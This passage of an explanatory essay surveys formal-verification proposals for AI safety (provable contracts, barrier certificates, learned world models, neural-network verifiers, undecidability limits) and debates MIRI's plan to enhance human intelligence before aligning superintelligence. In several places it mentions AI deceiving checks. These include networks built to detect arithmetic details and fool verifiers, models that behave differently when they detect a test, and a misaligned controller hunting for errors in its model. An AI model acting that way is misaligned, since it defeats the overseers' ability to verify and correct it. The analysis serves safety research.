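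The plan for chips that run only proven programs extends to other devices, which would act only after secure hardware had checked a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a provable contract. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat all of them. Further contracts would govern how people could change the rules.

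The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with human-level ability across the board. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This argument supports a weaker claim than the subtitle makes. A proof may exist but be too long for any machine to find, so the lack of a known proof does not mean that there is a flaw. Some flaws are also harmless in practice, so it is often enough to prove that the probability of failure is small. For example, anyone can break into an encrypted file by guessing the key, but a lucky guess at a 256-bit key is so unlikely that nobody worries about it.

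Tegmark and Omohundro worry that turning everything an AI has learned into code may itself require a human-level AI. If so, their own method would become available only after the dangerous system already existed.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. A line-by-line proof is one example. Systems that involve chance often allow a more compact kind, a mathematical function that works as a danger score. The alternatives are simulation, which can miss a rare accident because it tests only a sample of cases, and exact calculation, which becomes impractical for large systems. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), this is why engineers use certificates, which put a lower limit on the probability of staying safe without requiring its exact value.

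Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, start from a standard rule. Take a function V that is never negative and meets two conditions:

- from any safe state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now;
- in every unsafe state, V is at least 1.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no higher than V's starting value. V behaves like a gambler's money in a game where the odds are even or against him. If he starts with 6 pence, he has at most a 6% chance of ever holding a pound, because otherwise he could leave with more money on average than he brought.

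Now simplify the tank. Its level rises by 1 with probability 0.4 and falls by 1 with probability 0.6. The run ends at level 0, and level 10 is unsafe. Let V(x) = 1.5^(x−10), where x is the level. One step up multiplies V by 1.5 and one step down divides it by 1.5, so its average after the next step is

0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) / 1.5 = 0.6 × V(x) + 0.4 × V(x) = V(x)

V therefore stays constant on average and equals 1.5^0 = 1 at level 10, so both conditions hold. If the tank starts at level 3, the probability of ever reaching level 10 is at most 1.5^(−7), or about 0.059.

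The exact probability is about 0.042. The ceiling is slightly too high because V is still 0.017 at level 0, where the danger is over. Checking the certificate takes one small sum for each level from 1 to 9 and a look at V at level 10, without tracing any of the water's possible paths. The check is the same whether V came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

For larger systems, researchers use computers to search for V. Abate and colleagues assume that V is a polynomial and use software to solve for its coefficients. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as V. Abate and colleagues also proved that, for many requirements about long-run behaviour, a certificate can come arbitrarily close to the true probability, though the theorem doesn't make that certificate easy to find.

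Suppose, however, that the real tank rises with probability 0.5. The probability of reaching level 10 from level 3 is then 3/10, about five times the ceiling. The proof is still valid, but the guarantee is false for the real tank. There, V grows by about 8% a step on average, so the rule does not apply. Checking the proof would not reveal this, because the proof assumes the figure of 0.4.

The company could use a more cautious model, in which the probability of rising may be anything up to 0.5 and may change from step to step. V(x) = x/10 is a valid certificate for that model, and the ceiling on the probability of a flood from level 3 becomes 0.3. This guarantee is true of the real tank, but few companies would accept one that allows up to a 30% chance of a flood. Broadening the model makes the guarantee more likely to be true, but also weakens it, and the result may be useless.

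Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is certain to meet its specification in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a value that has to be justified separately. In the real world, the policy then meets the specification for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so if ε is one in 10,000, the probability that it meets the specification for a full day is at least about 87%.

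### World models that machines learn

Nobody can write down a model of a cluttered kitchen the way engineers can for a water tank, so researchers are trying to learn world models from data and to measure how wrong those models are.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, did this for robots that see through a camera. They trained a neural network to compress images into short lists of numbers and predict how those numbers would change after each action. They then tested the network on recordings kept out of training and found an error size that all but a small share of its predictions stayed within. The planner allows for errors of up to this size at every step and searches for plans that stay safe in every future that could result. A second network, calibrated in a similar way, classifies which states are unsafe. On simulated and physical tasks, including handling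 a rope, the method reached more goals and was safer than earlier methods.

Guarantees of this kind need a lot of data when the acceptable risk is small. To keep the chance of failure over ten steps to 5%, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.5%. The formula that Nath and colleagues use then requires at least 199 test predictions. Keeping the chance over ten steps to one in a million requires about ten million. The method is therefore better suited to systems that can fail occasionally without serious harm, such as a robot that sometimes drops a cup, than to systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

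It also assumes that errors in use will resemble those in the recordings, but planning can make this assumption false. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the actions the planner picks. Nath and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the planner close to situations that the data covered.

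Another approach is to keep measuring the errors after the system goes into use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating them from live observations and lowering the system's confidence in its own safety to match. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes running the verifier while the agent learns. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut where its model predicts no collisions, but only because the model has no data on the forklifts that use the route. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. Delgrange also suggests that language models could write world models as short programs, which existing verification software could check and send back with counterexamples. His paper is a research agenda, and he has not yet built the full system. It is disputed whether any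 such model could be good enough for an AI that acts among people.

### The claim in full

The guarantee for the water company would be that the probability of an overflow in the next 24 hours is at most one in 100,000, if the tank behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the sensors and the valve work as described, and the program in use is the one in the proof. It would not apply beyond those 24 hours, and it would cover a burst pipe in the next street only if the specification included that.

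The claim also includes nothing about what the AI system is trying to do. A controller that aimed to flood the substation could have the same guarantee, as long as it had almost no chance of succeeding. Supporters see this as the main attraction, because the guarantee doesn't require solving alignment first. The drawback is that nothing restrains such a controller where the model is wrong, and a clever one would have a strong reason to look for errors in the model.

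Ammann concludes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people should concentrate on auditing those. She notes that even a stored theorem is true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Because the assumptions are written down, a regulator who doubts the figure of 0.4 can send someone to measure the tank, without trusting the company or understanding its neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival countries could check each other's AI in the same way, much as they ratified nuclear treaties in large part because each side could verify what the other was doing.

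## Objections to guarantees about the physical world

The threats that people fear most from AI involve viruses, human bodies and whole societies, which are harder to measure than a water tank. Sceptics doubt that anyone can model them well enough for a proof to give much assurance, and they point out that proofs have covered only a small part of even much simpler machines.

### Verified software on an unverified spacecraft

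Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover hardware, so a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have destroyed the rover. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If both figures are right, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

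A proof applies to a machine only as far as the symbols in the proof accurately describe the machine. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, use formal methods to check some of the onboard software, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so the fact that nobody sells one suggests that it is very hard to produce.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models that agree with it and with experiment. But knowing the basic laws isn't enough to calculate every effect that follows from them. Nobody has worked out how water freezes under high pressure from quantum theory alone, for example. Scientists fill such gaps with measurements, and engineers add safety margins for effects they can't calculate. Margins are good enough for bridges, and the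 ceiling on the tank's risk of overflowing was a guarantee of this kind. Such a guarantee is an estimate with stated assumptions, which is useful but much weaker than "proof" suggests.

### Harmless DNA

The most heated dispute concerns machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro would let these machines run only with a proof of safety, and they wrote that AI would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". Taken literally, this means predicting what any sequence could do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know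 what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Defenders answer that the actual proposal is weaker than the one critics attack. Tegmark and Omohundro also give the example of synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", a guarantee that requires almost no biology. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden genomes and refuse any order that shares, say, a 50-letter stretch with one of them. Proving that it does this correctly is an ordinary program verification problem.

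Both readings have support in the paper, but they offer very different protection. A list of banned sequences would stop someone from copying smallpox, which today's machines do not provably prevent. It would not stop a new virus, and the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's example use AI to design one. A stricter machine could make only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless, and Omohundro favours extreme caution wherever nobody can tell what is safe. The proof would again be easy, but researchers could no longer order anything new, including most of what they need to develop medicines.

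The same difficulty arises outside biology. Suppose a company wants to prove that its program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The company can prove that the program does what it should, because that depends on the program's own code, but whether the program is harmless to others depends on flaws in computers the company has never seen. A series of ordinary requests might trigger one of those flaws. Ruling out misinformation is harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead when posted with the wrong caption, and a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or where they will repeat it.

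### Missing measurements and unseen machines

To predict what a virus would do to a patient, even a perfect model would need very detailed data on the starting state of the patient's body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks.

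Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of initial conditions only in a footnote, but their framework offers a partial answer, since the model can allow for a range of values where a measurement is missing. This works if the range is narrow, as it was for the water company's customers. A range wide enough to cover every human body would include people with fatal peanut allergies, so a verifier that had to keep everyone safe would reject peanut butter. The amount of data a proof needs therefore depends on the requirement, and the synthesiser with a list of forbidden genomes needs data only about the order it receives.

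Even if somebody proves a synthesiser safe, a buyer still has to check that their machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. A full check would mean taking the machine apart, and the inspector might still miss something. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. To show that a proof applies to the chatbot, the developer would have to give inspectors continuous access to its hardware and source code. AI companies are unlikely to agree to that, and the access would itself create a security risk.

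Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that detects tampering. The factory would place a secret key inside a chip, which would use it to sign messages that anyone could check from a distance. If sensors detected that somebody had opened the case, the chip would erase the key and could never sign again. Buyers would have to trust a few factories instead of inspecting every machine, which would be a real gain. But they would also have to trust the sensors, which are physical devices that an attacker may learn to fool.

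The scheme also does nothing about an AI running on hardware that nobody knows about, a problem Omohundro calls potentially huge. He hopes every AI will eventually run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous.

Hatfield-Dodds has a broader objection to world models, which is that they only replace the task of persuading people that an AI system is safe with the task of persuading them that the model matches reality. He would rather see the effort go directly into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He is right that somebody still has to be persuaded, but this is easier when the model is simple, like that of a water tank. A model of how voters respond to propaganda may be no easier to check than the AI itself. Threat modelling also complements formal proof, since people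 need it to decide what the specification should forbid.

### How large a network can be verified

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks have far too many weights to reason about, and that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is much too big for verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They expect that the provable systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking actions, so the size limit matters mainly for proofs about the network itself.

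Most verifiers track ranges of values. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this calculation through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other answer, this proves that the network gives the right answer for every input in the range.

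A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron's possible values loses information about how neurons depend on one another. If a later neuron subtracts x from x, the result is always zero, but when the range of x is 0.2 wide, such a verifier will place the result anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. Better verifiers track the dependencies and split a range into smaller cases when the answer is unclear, but each split can double the number of cases.

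Researchers compare these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tests that include the following:

| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions put to a chatbot | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a question land in the same category |
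| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys ten fixed rules |
| Image classifiers built as small transformers, the design behind language models | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly |

The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and thirteen tools took part in 2026. But the largest network, VGG16, has been a test problem since 2022. The transformers are thousands of times smaller than a small language model, and their designers removed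 layers to make them easier to verify.

The properties are also narrow. Most of the problems are about whether a small change to the input can change the answer. Others involve fixed rules, such as those for aircraft, or limits on the output, such as voltage limits in a power grid. The chatbot filter comes closest to a safety rule for a language model, because one version detects when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The proof covers only this tiny filter, and nobody verifies the earlier step, in which a much larger language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

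Requiring proofs also reduces accuracy and takes time. One image classifier in the competition, trained specially to make proofs easier, labelled 85% of its test images correctly. The verifier could prove the label both correct and stable for only 60% of the images. For another 14%, it had neither proved nor disproved this after 1,000 seconds.

Researchers can prove something about much larger models without analysing their weights. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. Its software takes one prompt and uses the model to calculate the probability of each possible next word-piece. It extends the most likely beginnings first, and a separate checker judges every complete answer. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 15%. The other 25% is unexplored, so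 the true chance of an acceptable answer must lie between 60% and 85%.

In one test, researchers gave five models 300 prompts designed to draw out abusive text. They counted a prompt as safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving an acceptable reply. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was safe on 142 prompts and unsafe on 54, and the rest were undecided. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was safe on one. Each prompt took about two minutes.

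These results show that Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too sweeping, but the guarantees are narrow. Each one covers a single prompt, and the replies were at most 32 word-pieces long. The computation required grows very rapidly with reply length, so the method could not cover an AI agent that works for hours. Another neural network decided what counted as abusive, so the proof is only as reliable as that network's judgement.

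### Rounding errors

Hatfield-Dodds adds that most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. For example, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in their neurons, always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, however, it gives 0.9375 when x is 15 and slightly less when x is 15.000003. A mathematically correct proof that the function never falls would therefore not hold for the program.

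*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight tools that take rounding into account on 912 verification problems from neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, a tool gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. None could reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Tools that ignore rounding can prove resistance to small input changes for networks with over a million neurons, so accounting for the real arithmetic limits verification to far smaller networks.

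For most networks, the rounding errors are tiny, but an attacker can exploit them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer running them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. A proof about idealised arithmetic is therefore reasonable evidence about a network unless someone designed it to deceive a verifier, in which case the proof is poor evidence.

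### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that proving an AI safe is mathematically impossible. Their argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained.

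*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, explains the reasoning with a short program. This program runs another program, P, and then does something unsafe. The combined program is unsafe exactly when P stops. A test that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no test can detect, for all programs, a property of behaviour that some have and others lack. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

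Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one that returned the larger of two numbers. It also allows a test that approves a program when it finds a proof and otherwise returns "don't know". A gatekeeper needs only a test of that kind, and engineers can write their programs so that proofs are easy to find. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment. They conclude that designers should build AI from operations already proved to be aligned, and should make sure that it always stops.

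More pessimistic papers tend to blur this distinction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a general-purpose AGI is undecidable. That is correct for a single test that must work on all such systems, but it does not rule out a proof for an individual system.

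Alfonseca and colleagues also argued that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER replied that engineers could build it not to. This would be a serious restriction, because today's AI agents write and run programs all the time. A gatekeeper would need a proof for each program and would sometimes block a harmless one.

Verification can also be possible in principle but take too long. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects examples. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. For a simple class of transformers, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that checking whether two of them always behave alike can require memory that grows exponentially with their size. Großmann notes that these results describe the worst case. The best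 tool in the competition settled 94% of the main track's problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. Developers who want a proof can avoid the worst cases by choosing and training networks to be easier to verify.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A newer result concerns the AI that does the checking. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

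- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted, meaning that people assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can prove the answer.

Suppose an AI system, A, judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes as input another program, P, and a record, T, of A at work.

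1. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A concluding that P always stops.
2. If it is not, G stops at once.
3. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, T) and then returns a different output from the one P gave.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that stop. But A can never confirm this. If it did, and T were the record of that confirmation, then G, given G and T as input, would run itself on that same input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible. A must therefore return "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G stops.

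Similar arguments work for other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Retraining A to recognise G does not help, because the new version has a new G. Relaxing the standard helps little. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered a system that only has to estimate, to within 0.25, the probability that a program stops. Such a system still has to abstain on at least one program that stops with a probability of at least 99%.

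In practice, this limit seems to matter little for safety. An accurate and trusted gatekeeper will refuse some programs that people can prove harmless, but those people can present their own proof. The programs in the theorem are also highly artificial, since each one refers to the system judging it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem does count against any promise of a checker that is never wrong and never less capable than a person. The human proof also depends entirely on trusting A, so it fails if A is wrong about even one program that G might run.

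### The price of a proof

Omohundro claims that if a system really does guarantee a property, a proof exists, and people benefit from having it written down. He thinks many critics have this backwards and take him to be claiming that formal methods can guarantee any property somebody might want. He accepts that the rarity of formal methods in industry is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expects past practice to be a poor guide because attackers will become much stronger and proofs will become much easier to produce.

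Engineers have usually proved software correct only when the expected cost of failure exceeded the cost of the proof. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of being exploited and would cost a company £1 million if it were. Removing the flaw is worth £10,000, so a £100,000 proof is not worth buying. If AI lets attackers find nearly every flaw and the chance rises to 50%, the same proof is worth £500,000. If AI also cuts the price of the proof to £1,000, buying it is clearly worthwhile.

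AI seems to be making verification tools easier to build. Two researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built the runner-up in the 2026 competition in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Making proofs easier to write would help most where people can already specify what they want. Omohundro's own priority is infrastructure, such as software without security holes and chips that do not leak cryptographic keys, where the main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. Easier proofs would not solve the problem of guaranteeing that a machine makes only harmless DNA, because nobody knows enough biology to state what the proof should say.

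## The argument for making humans smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody knows enough about minds to align a superintelligence, and that researchers of today's ability are unlikely to learn enough in time. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, MIRI proposes halting the development of advanced AI and using the time to produce researchers somewhat more capable than Einstein.

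### One critical try

Engineers usually learn from failure. When early rockets exploded on the launch pad, their designers built better ones. MIRI argues that nobody could learn from a misaligned superintelligence, because it would kill everyone. The first AI powerful enough to kill everyone must therefore already be aligned, even though its designers could only have tested their methods on weaker systems.

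MIRI believes that alignment has a solution, but doubts that today's researchers could tell a real solution from one that just looks good. It compares them to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to turn lead into gold, as someone who understands nuclear physics does, or merely had a promising recipe. Their mistakes did little harm, because a failed recipe only wasted some lead.

A few people have done better, such as Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, decades before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. MIRI hopes that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it actually would. They would still make mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident in a new field.

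Einstein is a selective example. He also spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed, so even with great ability he could not reliably tell which of his ideas would work. The idea that a little more ability would fix this is a guess, and MIRI says only that it "might."

MIRI rejects the more popular idea, which Carlsmith favours, of having AI do the alignment research. MIRI thinks an AI able to solve problems that the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its answers. Enhanced people's technical work would be just as hard to check, but MIRI sees much less reason to fear their motives. Humans come "pre-aligned", since the cleverest people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else.

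### Why MIRI wants a halt first

Suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years of research away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced people double the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive first, they would have to speed up alignment research more than one and a half times as much as AI development. If AI development were halted, any progress on alignment would help.

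MIRI expects that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades of work, and it wants AI companies shut down before that work begins. It therefore does not offer enhancement as a way to win a race against those companies. Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who promotes human enhancement, similarly calls a pause or slowdown the top priority in *New cause area* (2026), but argues that humanity would still need a way out of it eventually.

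MIRI currently finds enhancement the most promising of the ways out it wants people to explore. *If Anyone Builds It* calls enhancement's prospects very uncertain and invites people who dislike the idea to support the halt anyway. Enhanced researchers might be useful even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, suggests they could design better treaties and institutions, and that faster medical progress would leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

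### Would smarter people build dangerous AI faster?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has examined both sides of this question in detail. He has a stake in the answer because he works on enhancement. He shares MIRI's assumption that advanced AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. He defines strong enhancement as a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, and he assumes it would be available to anyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and wrong.

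*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) starts with the reversal test, from a paper co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Few people think making everyone less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. The second argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore matter most for tasks like alignment, which people have to get right the first time.

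He also expects smarter AI developers to take the danger more seriously. A person who understands infection recoils from a used needle, even though the virus is invisible. He thinks a sufficiently able developer would similarly see the danger of superintelligence vividly enough to stop.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* is his attempt to talk himself out of this position. He doubts many of the objections in it, but says that some give him "real pause". The most awkward objection for MIRI's plan is that brilliant people would speed up the search for new AI principles more than large training runs, because the search depends mainly on difficult ideas, while training runs depend on money and chips. The search needs only discussion and ordinary computers, and inspectors would have trouble finding it. A halt enforced by monitoring data centres could therefore miss the research that enhanced people were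 best at. This would be a serious gap if Byrnes is right that one graphics card could run a human-level system.

Regulation might not keep up, because most voters and lawmakers would not be enhanced and would still need time to understand the danger and negotiate rules. Alignment research might also gain less from the new talent than AI development would. AI developers can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work, whereas alignment researchers get little useful feedback and often have to understand all the known obstacles before they can tell where to look. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would gain mainly from a few extremely able people, while AI development would also gain from many people who were merely cleverer than average.

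Finally, intelligence may grow without wisdom. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Programmes would probably aim to raise IQ because it is easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable test of wisdom.

As some evidence for this worry, a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that several million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on AI risk, even though the subject is now famous. Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement requires both intelligence and other, rarer traits. People who have those traits would still achieve more with a higher IQ, but IQ is a poor substitute for the traits themselves.

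People may ignore AI risk because they have considered it and disagree, which weakens the commenter's evidence. The evidence still counts against the hope that smarter developers would stop voluntarily. The reversal test is also inconclusive, because institutions have adapted to people's current intelligence and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. Benson-Tilsen's arguments imply that halting AI development matters more than enhancing intelligence, and that very large gains for a few people would be better than a general rise.

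### Millidge's counterargument

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, thinks making humans smarter first would replace a hard alignment problem with a harder one. In a November 2025 blog post, Millidge considers a full-scale programme that selects and edits embryos, grows them in artificial wombs and aims for IQs of 300 or more. At US$100,000 per person, a trillion dollars would pay for 10 million such people each year. Everyone else would soon depend on their decisions, so their values would matter as much as those of an advanced AI.

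He argues that we already know human values are unreliable. People have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, and wealth and power tend to corrupt them. Clever sociopaths can plan betrayals and coups while behaving perfectly whenever someone is watching, which is what developers fear AI systems might do.

Millidge then compares the means of control that people have over the two kinds of mind:

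| Task | With an AI system | With an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how it learns | Developers choose the learning algorithm, the data and the rewards | Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm or how genes shape character in detail |
| Read its thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and probe its internal signals without its noticing | Scanners pick up very little, and the person knows about them |
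| Control its experience | Developers can keep it in a simulation | People live in the world and seek out their own information |
| Pause it or undo a change | Developers can stop it, restore a saved version or test several copies | Nobody can pause a brain or restore an earlier state |
| Correct it | Further training can adjust every weight | Rewards and punishments are crude, and people may learn the opposite lesson |
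| Repeat a success | Developers can copy one aligned system exactly | Every person is different, so each needs aligning separately |

Experiments on people would also be far slower. A developer can train many AI systems and compare them, but a geneticist who wanted to know how a genome affects character would have to wait about 20 years for a child with that genome to grow up. The geneticist couldn't learn this from existing populations, because they contain few or no people at the extremes the programme aims for. Millidge concludes that if we can't align machines we designed and can edit, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

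He grants that the human route has one advantage, time. He estimates that the whole programme would take 40 to 50 years, and the birth of the first children would give a clear warning that a deadline was approaching. Neuroscientists might meanwhile learn to read and correct brains. But that knowledge would probably also let someone copy a brain into a computer or build AI on the same principles, and then nobody would need the enhanced people. The route therefore makes sense only in a narrow range of futures.

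Millidge denies that human biology gives people some special access to human values that might make enhancement the better route. He thinks that the morals we would want an AI to have are mostly cultural and spread through language, so a language model can learn them from text, whereas our innate drives include many of the selfish desires that morality restrains. Human values have also changed so much that most past societies would have regarded ours as a moral decline, and the values of enhanced people might move just as far from ours.

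### Shared motives against better controls

Millidge focuses on how many ways there are to correct a mind that has gone wrong, while MIRI cares more about how similar the mind is to ours at the start. *If Anyone Builds It* states that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, whereas even an AI trained to sound human is vastly different from us. Correction may matter less for a mind that starts out like ours, just as a hospital doesn't need to be able to restore a surgeon to an earlier version because most surgeons don't want to kill their patients.

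Millidge's controls are also weaker than they appear in his table. Developers know the training algorithm, but they can't inspect the goals it produces, and some models already behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Copying is a danger as well as a benefit, because a misaligned AI could run as a million copies within hours, while a malicious genius remains one person thinking at the speed of a biological brain. Mistakes with enhanced people would probably do harm more slowly and be easier to survive, even though nobody could undo them.

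His argument about culture is also unconvincing. A language model can describe our morals accurately without being moved by them, and so can a human sociopath. If Byrnes is right that kindness depends on innate drives, ordinary human biology supplies something that text does not. Millidge is more convincing when he says that the same biology supplies ambition and deceit. MIRI needs people at least as trustworthy as the best of us, and being human does not guarantee that.

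### How far the assumption holds

MIRI's claim is about "modestly smarter" people and Millidge's is about people with IQs of 300, so both could be right. Measured correlations between IQ and personality traits are mostly below 0.3. With a correlation of 0.25, people with an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above the average, would typically be one standard deviation from the average on the trait. They would not seem strange, because about one person in six is at least that far from the average in the same direction. If the same relationship still held at an IQ of 300, a typical person with that IQ would be 3.3 standard deviations from the average, further than all but about one in 2,000 people today.

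Nobody can check whether it holds, because no such people exist to measure. *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), an earlier list of dangers by Benson-Tilsen, gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. His height came from a hormonal disorder, but it suggests what can happen when one trait leaves the range the rest of the body can support. Selection for intelligence could also reduce an unmeasured trait, such as kindness. Yudkowsky himself has warned that breeding people to be nicer than anyone has ever been would take them outside the range of minds that evolution has tested.

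MIRI's plan is therefore safest if alignment needs only a little more intelligence than the best researchers have now. If it needs much more, the plan relies more heavily on the assumption of shared motives, and that assumption is also less likely to hold. MIRI gives no figure for how much would be enough.

### A population or a research team

Much of Millidge's case depends on enhancement happening at a large scale. With 10 million enhanced people a year, even a small percentage of sociopaths among them would be a large group, and society would have to depend on the rest. MIRI instead has in mind a team of researchers inside a carefully designed institution. It admits that people could reasonably fear a seizure of power, but thinks the danger is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start and their intelligence rises slowly. An institution that hires a few hundred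 people can reject applicants, so it does not need every enhanced person to be trustworthy.

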